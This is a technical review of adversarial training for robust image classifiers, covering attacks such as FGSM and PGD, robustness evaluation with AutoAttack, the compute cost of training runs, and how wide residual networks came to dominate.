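# The computational cost of adversarial training and its effect on the architectures of robust vision models

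## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist small, deliberate changes to their input. At each training step, a program first attacks the current network by altering the training images, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. It then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes adversarial training as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences. Running the attack at every step multiplies the computation needed for training, and the networks that score best tend to be very large.

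### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph that changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time. Networks trained on simple tasks can be vulnerable too. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack with a generous limit on the size of the change.

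Most of the research uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so a network receives it as 3,072 numbers. The full ImageNet collection has over 14 million images, but the name usually means a subset with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers report accuracy on the validation images because the labels of the test set are not public (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

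A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. The usual one limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is simply the largest change to any single value in the image:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. On CIFAR-10 the standard bound is ε = 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each of the image's 3,072 values may go up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and all of them may change at once. On ImageNet the usual bound is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes these limits from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. It also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who has full knowledge of the network.

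The ℓ∞ bound is mathematically convenient more than it is realistic, since a real attacker could just as well rotate the image or shift its colours. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small changes within this bound as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Gradients and the two standard attacks

A forward pass feeds an image through the network, layer by layer, to get a score for each class. A loss function then turns the scores and the correct label into one number, the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse to compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given quantity changed slightly.

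Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input image, and moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each value in the image.

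The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

L is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, raising the pixel value by the full ε where the sign is positive and lowering it by ε where the sign is negative. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method was designed to be fast, not optimal.

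Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

S is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. (The name says descent although the attack climbs the loss; it is descent on the negative loss.)

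In this example, a pixel has an original value of 120, with ε = 8 levels and α = 2. Its permitted range is 112 to 128. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in that range, which here is 125.

1. A forward and a backward pass give this value a gradient of, say, +0.003. The sign is positive, so the value rises by 2 to 127, which is within the range.
2. New passes on the altered image give +0.0004. The sign is again positive and the value rises to 129. That is one level too far, and the projection sets it back to 128.

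If the second gradient had been negative, the value would have gone back to 125. Such reversals happen because the other 3,071 values have also moved, which can change the best direction for this one. FGSM would have moved the value from 120 straight to 128 using only one gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attacks also clip values to between 0 and 255 to keep the image valid, so a value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0.

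### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training nests a maximisation inside a minimisation. For an image x with label y, the inner maximisation, or attack, finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation, or training, chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over images drawn from the data distribution D.

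The program draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The extra computation comes from the attack steps, each of which adds a forward and a backward pass.

Neither half of this procedure is fully guaranteed to work. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the weights, but the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. The support for the procedure is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would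 do much better.

TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the loss. It starts from an identity. A classifier fails on an image under attack either because it was wrong to begin with, or because it was right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of failure:

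$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the network's output f under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, balances the two terms. When they raised β from 1 to 5 on a small residual network, accuracy on clean images fell from 87.01% to 81.72%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.68% to 50.64%.

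The second term does not use the label y, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. The attack must start from the original image plus a little random noise, because at the original image itself the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

### Residual networks and how they get their names

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and usually 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. Each filter produces one output map, or channel, so a layer with 160 filters produces 160 channels. Every filter in the next layer takes all of these channels as input.

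Very deep stacks of these layers are hard to train. The residual block, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, adds its input to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

In this formula, x and y are the block's input and output, and F is typically two convolutional layers. The block only has to learn a correction to its input, and the addition needs no weights. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) pointed out that the gradient can bypass F, so many blocks in a very deep network may learn very little. They built shallower networks with more channels, called WideResNets, which became the standard choice for adversarial training.

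WideResNet-d-k has d layers and k times the usual number of channels. An initial layer precedes three groups of blocks with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, and the image shrinks from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8. With N blocks in each group, the depth is 6N + 4, as *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) states. WideResNet-34-10, the large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, therefore has five blocks per group and 160, 320 and 640 channels.

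The number of weights and the amount of arithmetic in a WideResNet grow with the square of the widening factor k, but only linearly with depth. A 3 by 3 layer from 64 channels to 64 channels has 36,864 weights, while the same layer at k = 10, from 640 to 640, has 3,686,400. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports about 36 million weights for WideResNet-28-10 and 266 million for WideResNet-70-16.

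### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so this measurement is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

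Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that measured robustness would no longer depend on how well the evaluator tuned the attack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

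The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the number moves with the attack.

| Attack (ε ≈ 8/255) | Measured by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% |
| FGSM | Mądry and colleagues | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, step 2/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, step 0.003 | Zhang and colleagues | 47.04% |
| PGD-20, step 2/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 44.04% |

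Even "PGD-20" does not identify an attack without the step size. The rows may not all describe the same weights, since Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy rather than 87.3%. Still, by the original authors' own measurement, accuracy drops by less than two points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, so their conjecture about gradient attacks held up rather well for their network.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences, and AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A common cause of these overestimates is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction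 to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. AutoAttack therefore includes a second version of PGD that uses a loss based on a ratio of score differences, in which the constant cancels out. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0.00% against the second version.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, runs AutoAttack on submitted models at fixed perturbation bounds. It excludes networks that have zero input gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the network much more robust. A separate column gives the best known estimate of robust accuracy, since other attacks sometimes lower a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

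That column matters for the models at the top of the table. Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ bound, the best of which is a WideResNet-94-16 with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. This model uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. For another MeanSparse model, a variant of WideResNet-70-16, RobustBench lists 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under an attack adapted to the added operation. The 75.28% may well be a few points too high for the same reason.

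Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel finds that the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard score an average of 7.59 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

By 2023 the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack had risen from 44% to 71%, and Debenedetti and colleagues observed that the leading models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. Over the same years researchers also changed the loss, the training schedule and the amount of data, so the leaderboard alone is not enough to identify what caused the gains. How did the cost of adversarial training affect the choice of networks, and did the gains come from the networks or the training methods?

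## What an adversarial training run costs

The amount of computation in a training run depends on the number of forward and backward passes and the arithmetic in each pass. Researchers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting each multiplication and each addition as one. An attack adds passes, and a larger network requires more arithmetic in every pass, so the two increases multiply.

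### One training step

An ordinary training step consists of one forward and one backward pass over a batch of images. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it computes two gradients at every layer. One is with respect to the layer's weights and is used to update them. The other is with respect to the layer's input and is used to compute the previous layer's gradients.

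A layer with 640 input and 640 output channels in WideResNet-28-10 applies each of its 3,686,400 weights at 8 × 8 = 64 positions, so a forward pass through the layer takes about 236 million multiplications. The backward pass computes two gradients, one for the layer's weights and one for its input, and each takes another 236 million. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

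An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients and compute only the input gradients, layer by layer, back to the image. This halves the compute for the backward pass, so an attack step takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation in a full CIFAR-10 training step with the TRADES loss and a 10-step attack. This table measures computation in forward passes.

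| Part of the step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Forward pass on the clean image, before the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass (1) and a backward pass to the image (1) | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and the attacked image, for the loss | 2 |
| Full backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The TRADES attack needs the network's output on the clean image before it can start. The weight update then uses both the clean and the adversarial image, which doubles the effective batch size and raises the total of the table's last two lines from 3 passes to 6. A TRADES training step therefore takes 27 passes, 9 times as many as the 3 in an ordinary step.

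The figure of 27 came from a FLOP counter in PyTorch, the software that Bartoldson and colleagues used for training. The breakdown accounts for it. They note that their program computes the clean output twice. Reusing the first result would save one pass and reduce the factor to about 8.7.

The original loss of Mądry and colleagues is cheaper because its weight update uses only the attacked image. With K attack steps, the costs in forward passes are:

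- ordinary training: 3
- adversarial training with the original loss: 2K + 3
- adversarial training with TRADES: 2K + 7

With a ten-step attack, the original loss takes 23 passes, or 7.7 times as many as ordinary training, and TRADES takes 17% more than the original loss. Debenedetti and colleagues put the increase from TRADES at only 8% for ten steps on a WideResNet-28-10, and at 30% for a single step. They describe the difference as one extra forward pass, which leaves out the second image in the backward pass. The choice of loss has little effect on the total for long attacks, because the attack accounts for most of the compute.

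### The K + 1 rule

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give a simpler rule: training with PGD-K takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. They reason that the gradient for the image takes about as much computation as the gradient for the weights, so each of the K attack steps takes about as much as an ordinary training step, and the weight update adds one more.

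Training against a K-step attack takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so FGSM training, which uses one step, takes twice as much. Shafahi and colleagues applied this rule to two earlier ImageNet projects. They estimated 11 times the ordinary computation for one, which trained against 10-step attacks, and 31 times for the other, which used 30 steps and ran on 128 GPUs.

The method of Debenedetti and colleagues leads to the same rule. Their profiler could not measure the FLOPs of backward passes, so they assumed that every backward pass, including those in the attack, takes twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. An attack step then takes as many FLOPs as 3 forward passes, and K attack steps plus the training update take as many as 3K + 3, which is K + 1 times the FLOPs of an ordinary training step.

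The whole disagreement is over the weight gradients during the attack:

$$\frac{3K+3}{3} = K+1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2K+3}{3} = 1+\frac{2K}{3}$$

For PGD-7 the two formulas give 8 and 5.7, and for PGD-10 they give 11 and 7.7. Which formula is right depends partly on how the program computes gradients. K + 1 applies if the program computes all the gradients at each attack step and discards those for the weights. A program that requests only the image gradient does about two thirds of the arithmetic of an ordinary training step at each attack step, so its total should be lower.

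### Measured training times

The best-known timing comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7. That is 13 hours against three days and 18 hours, a ratio of 6.9. (A depth of 32 does not fit the formula 6N + 4, so the layer count here must follow a slightly different convention.)

They also timed the same network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using two attack lengths. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, compared ordinary training with PGD-10 on two networks. They kept the hardware, settings and number of epochs (passes through the training set) the same, so theirs is the cleanest of these comparisons. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports times per epoch for a ResNet-50 under a 20-step attack on a recent consumer GPU.

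| Source and network | K | Ordinary | Adversarial | Measured ratio | 1 + 2K/3 | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Same, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Same, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 h | 14.7 h | 6.7 | 7.7 | 11 |
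| Same, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 h | 6.8 h | 6.2 | 7.7 | 11 |
| *Ignition Phase*, ResNet-50, one epoch | 20 | 19.25 s | 123.85 s | 6.4 | 14.3 | 21 |

K + 1 is too high in every row. The lower count is a little too low for the first three rows and too high for the rest.

The CIFAR-100 times allow a closer check because they include two attack lengths on one network. Going from two attack steps to seven added 3,104 minutes, or about 621 minutes per step. Subtracting the time for two steps from the 2,053 minutes of PGD-2 leaves 811 minutes, the same as ordinary training. Training time on this network therefore rises linearly with the number of attack steps. Each step adds 77% of the ordinary training time, which falls between the 67% of the careful count and the 100% of the K + 1 rule.

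*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports 233 minutes for ordinary training of a 34-layer WideResNet and 2,713 minutes for PGD-10. The ratio, 11.6, is close to the 11 that K + 1 gives for ten attack steps, but the match probably doesn't reflect the cost of the attack steps alone. The paper also reports 1,134 minutes for PGD-3 and 1,574 for PGD-5, so the adversarial times rise by about 226 minutes per step. Extrapolating to zero steps gives about 450 minutes, nearly double the ordinary time. The adversarial runs lasted 105 epochs, but the paper doesn't give the number for the ordinary run. If it had only about half as many, the ratio for runs of equal length is closer to 6.

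Some ratios fall below even the careful count because an ordinary step also includes work that no attack repeats, such as loading the images and updating the weights. This work lengthens ordinary training but not the attack, which lowers the ratio. In *Ignition Phase*, the 20 attack steps took 104.6 seconds per epoch, or 5.2 seconds each. If an attack step amounts to two forward passes, the three passes of an ordinary epoch should take about 8 seconds, but the epoch took 19. More than half of the ordinary time must have gone to other work.

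Splitting the work over several GPUs can have a similar effect. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), training against a 7-step attack took roughly six times as long as ordinary training when both used two GPUs, but only about twice as long when both used eight. The attacks used a different norm, which doesn't change the number of passes. The GPUs exchange weight gradients once per update, regardless of the number of attack steps, so this exchange probably took up much of the ordinary training time on eight GPUs.

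The ratio of training times depends on the hardware and software as much as on adversarial training itself. FLOP counts are better for comparing training recipes, provided that both counts use the same convention for the attack.

### From one step to a whole run

The arithmetic of a run is a simple product:

$$\text{FLOPs} = \text{passes per image} \times \text{FLOPs per forward pass} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

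Debenedetti and colleagues measured 10.5 GFLOPs (billion FLOPs) for a forward pass of one image through WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 GFLOPs for WideResNet-70-16. The larger network has been at or near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for years, and 400 epochs is a common length for training it. With 50,000 images per epoch, the network processes 20 million images. Training it with TRADES and ten attack steps takes

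$$27 \times 77.6 \times 10^{9} \times 50{,}000 \times 400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Ordinary training of the same network for the same time would need 3 passes per image instead of 27, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Counting a full backward pass for every attack step would raise the adversarial total to 37 passes and 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The two ways of counting differ by more than a third on the same run, which matters when comparing FLOP figures from different papers.

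The next table applies the product to both networks. Its last row uses the network size and training length of the best run in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

| Network | Training | Epochs | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 400 | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES, 10 steps | 400 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ordinary | 400 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
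| WideResNet-70-16 | TRADES, 10 steps | 400 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| WideResNet-70-16 | TRADES, 10 steps | 2,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |

Moving from the small network to the large one multiplies training compute by 7.4, and adding the attack multiplies it by 9. Adversarial training of the small network therefore takes slightly more compute than ordinary training of the large one. Adversarial training of the large network takes 66 times as much compute as ordinary training of the small one.

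Training length has grown more than any other factor. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of leading CIFAR-10 methods, runs lasted 110 to 200 epochs without synthetic data and up to 2,400 with it. These researchers keep each epoch at 50,000 images when they add synthetic data and change only the mixture, for example to 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. But training can usefully continue for much longer when there are millions of different images to draw on. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, over twenty times the 400-epoch example.

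Debenedetti and colleagues report that 400 epochs of 10-step TRADES took more than 16 days on a machine with four Nvidia V100 GPUs. They call the network "WideResNet-76-10", but that size is not among those they tested, and they probably mean WideResNet-70-16. If so, 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs over 64 GPU-days is 7.6 trillion operations per second on each GPU, roughly half of the V100's peak single-precision rate, which is a believable speed for real training. Ordinary training requires a ninth of the computation, so it would take just under two days.

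Adversarial training takes even more compute on ImageNet because the images are larger and there are far more of them. Shafahi and colleagues needed 10,435 minutes, a little over a week, to train a ResNet-50 with only two attack steps on a workstation with four P100 GPUs. They say few teams had trained robust ImageNet models by 2019 because it took so much compute. Researchers have made many attempts to shorten or recycle the attack for the same reason.

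The attack adds no computation once the network is trained, because a robust classifier needs one forward pass per image, just like an ordinary classifier of the same design. A larger network, however, needs more computation for every image, so the factor of 7.4 between the two WideResNets remains after training.

### Why the constant is 7822

Bartoldson and colleagues also give a shortcut that needs only the number of weights N and the number of training images D, counting an image again each time the network sees it:

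$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \, N D$$

For WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights and 20 million images, this formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹, the same as the count by passes. Its constant is 1,300 times larger than the one in the corresponding formula for language models, 6ND, where D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes.

In a language model's forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOPs. If the backward pass is counted as two forward passes, a training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, or 6 FLOPs per weight per token. Adversarial training raises this to 27 forward passes, or 54 FLOPs.

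The rest comes from convolution, in which each weight does its multiplication and addition at every position in the image. The number of positions depends on the layer. In a WideResNet with k = 10, typical layers in the three groups look like this:

| Group | Channels | Weights per layer | Positions | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 230,400 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 236 million |
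| Second | 320 | 921,600 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 236 million |
| Third | 640 | 3,686,400 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 236 million |

Each group has twice as many channels as the one before, and so four times as many weights per layer, but only a quarter as many positions. Layers in all three groups therefore need the same amount of arithmetic. Dividing the total multiplications in one layer from each group by their total weights shows that a weight is used at about 146 positions on average. The full constant should then be close to 27 × 2 × 146, or 7,884, which is within 1% of 7,822. The difference is due to layers that this estimate leaves out, such as the first one in each group, which has fewer input channels.

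The network's depth and width don't appear in this calculation because adding blocks to all three groups, or multiplying all the channels by the same factor, changes the number of weights and the arithmetic together. This explains why Bartoldson and colleagues found that the formula's error was at most 1% across 233 combinations of network and dataset, with networks from 6 million to 316 million weights. The formula would need a new constant for a different attack length, another image size or a network with differently shaped groups.

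The calculation also shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of how much compute different designs need for training. Each weight in the first group of a WideResNet requires 16 times as much arithmetic as one in the third. Moving blocks from the third group to the first could therefore reduce the number of weights without reducing the compute needed for training.

### Memory

Attacks with more steps take longer but use hardly any more memory. During a forward pass, the program stores each layer's output because the backward pass needs it to compute gradients. After each attack step, it can discard these outputs and reuse the memory for the next step. Peak memory therefore depends on the most demanding single step. With TRADES, this is the weight update, when the program has to hold the outputs for the clean and attacked images at the same time.

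Two other common features of robust training do need more memory, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. One is weight averaging, in which the program keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. They say this doubles memory use, since the program stores both sets of weights, but the doubling can apply only to the weights. A second copy of WideResNet-70-16's 266 million weights takes about 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the stored layer outputs for a large batch take much more.

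The other is the activation function, an operation that a network applies to each value between its layers. WideResNets originally used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Many robust versions use smooth alternatives such as GELU, which needs about 1.5 times as much memory as ReLU, according to the same source. If this increase applies to the stored layer outputs, it is the more serious of the two, because those outputs take up more memory as the batch size grows. When a batch no longer fits in memory, the researcher has to use smaller batches or more GPUs.

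### Tuning, testing and repeated runs

All of these figures are for a single run with settings chosen in advance. Finding good settings takes many runs, each with its own attacks. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) reports tests of 19,208 configurations on three combinations of network and dataset. The tests took about 50,000 GPU hours, or nearly six years on one GPU, even though no run lasted longer than 16 epochs.

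In one study, adversarial training increased the computation needed for a run by up to seven times. The tests used schedules that begin with ordinary training and switch to adversarial training later. Allowing each phase its own learning rate, momentum and batch size raised the number of distinct configurations to search from 320 to 2,560. Compared with using the same settings in both phases, separate settings reduced the error on attacked images by up to 43% and on clean images by up to 80%. The gains between the best configurations of each kind were much smaller, averaging 5% for attacked images and 9% for clean ones.

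Full-length runs take too much compute for searches of this kind. One run of the large WideResNet takes 16 days on four GPUs, or 1,536 GPU hours, so 50,000 hours would be enough for about 32 runs. Debenedetti and colleagues used more than ten thousand GPU hours to train 320 models, most of which needed much less compute than that WideResNet. Bartoldson and colleagues first trained preliminary models to choose the batch size and learning rate for each dataset size. They found that the best learning rate fell from 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million, so settings tuned on a short run may not suit a long one.

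Testing also adds computation. A 40-step PGD attack takes the equivalent of about 80 forward passes per image, or 800,000 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. One epoch of 10-step TRADES takes the equivalent of 27 passes for each of the 50,000 training images, or 1.35 million. Running the full PGD-40 test after every epoch would therefore increase the run's computation by about 60%.

AutoAttack takes even more compute, so researchers usually run it only on the finished network. During training, Debenedetti and colleagues ran PGD-40 on part of the test set and kept the version of the network that did best. Bartoldson and colleagues compared most of their models using PGD-40, which they noted tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. Using PGD-40 instead of AutoAttack is reasonable for ranking similar networks.

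The computation required also limits how often researchers repeat a run. Two runs with identical settings give slightly different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Wang and colleagues write that reporting this variation for every experiment would have taken too much computation. They measured it for one of their least demanding settings, a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, and found 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs. By the count above, the five runs together took less computation than a single 400-epoch run of WideResNet-70-16.

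If other settings vary about as much, a one-point gap between two robust networks is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 0.2-point gap could easily be. For the largest networks, similar variation is an assumption, because their published results usually come from one run each.

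## From small convolutional networks to wide residual networks

Researchers began with small networks, but within about three years they had moved to much larger ones because small networks could not fit the attacked images. They did this even though each additional weight takes several times more computation to train when every training step includes an attack.

### The first networks, 2014 to 2016

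The earliest adversarial examples came from L-BFGS, a general optimisation algorithm that needs many gradients per image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that this much computation made it difficult to experiment with adversarial training. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so it could generate new adversarial examples at every training step.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial training on MNIST with a maxout network, which has no convolutions and whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training cut the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Widening the layers from 240 units to 1,600 multiplied the number of weights between two such layers by 44. With ordinary training, the wider network overfitted and its clean error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, its clean error averaged 0.78%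 over five runs, although a new rule for when to stop training may explain part of the gain. The adversarially trained network's error under FGSM was 17.9%, against 89.4% for a maxout network trained normally.

This was an early sign that adversarial training can use capacity that ordinary training cannot. But Mądry and colleagues later wrote that networks trained this way were completely vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

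*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) followed *Explaining and Harnessing* and treats FGSM training as one of a family of penalties on the gradient. Its MNIST experiments used similarly small models: a plain network with sigmoid units, a maxout network and a convolutional maxout network.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They used Inception v3, a large convolutional network whose blocks apply filters of several sizes side by side, and trained it on 50 machines, each processing 32 images at each step. A run of 150,000 steps processed 240 million images, or about 187 epochs.

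The program attacked half of the images in each batch, taking a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. One attack step takes as much computation as two forward passes, so attacking half the images raised the average from three passes per image to four. This was an increase of only about a third, and most of the computation came from training on ImageNet itself.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a deeper version with two extra Inception blocks. The bounds in this table are in pixel levels, and the attack is the one-step attack used in training.

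| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 78.4% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 77.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Deeper version | ordinary | 78.7% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper version | adversarial | 78.1% | 75.7% | 74.4% |

To test the effect of size more cleanly, they kept the design fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. With ordinary training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width, but with adversarial training it kept rising with width and came close to 1 for one-step attacks at double width. They could not train networks large enough to find where the trend ends.

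None of this protected the network against stronger attacks. When the attacker repeated the step many times with ε = 16, accuracy fell to 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on such multi-step examples, but called it "computationally costly" and gained no robustness from it. They suggested that resisting these attacks might require much larger models.

### The capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues

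A year later, Mądry and colleagues tested this suggestion by training networks of several sizes on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples.

The smallest MNIST network had one convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and a fully connected layer with 64 units. Each larger network doubled all three numbers. Max-pooling follows each convolutional layer and keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values, halving the image's height and width. The fully connected layer therefore receives a 7 by 7 grid from each channel, or 196 inputs in the smallest network. Most of the weights are in this layer, and their number quadruples with each doubling.

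| Capacity scale | Filters | Fully connected units | Weights in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 12,544 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 802,816 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |

The smallest networks learned accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but under PGD training with a bound of 0.3 of the pixel range they predicted the same digit for every image. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the published plot as a jump in robust accuracy from roughly 10% to 90% at scale 4, followed by a slower rise to about 95%. The largest network in the table has the same layers as the one Mądry and colleagues used for their main MNIST results. It kept 93.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

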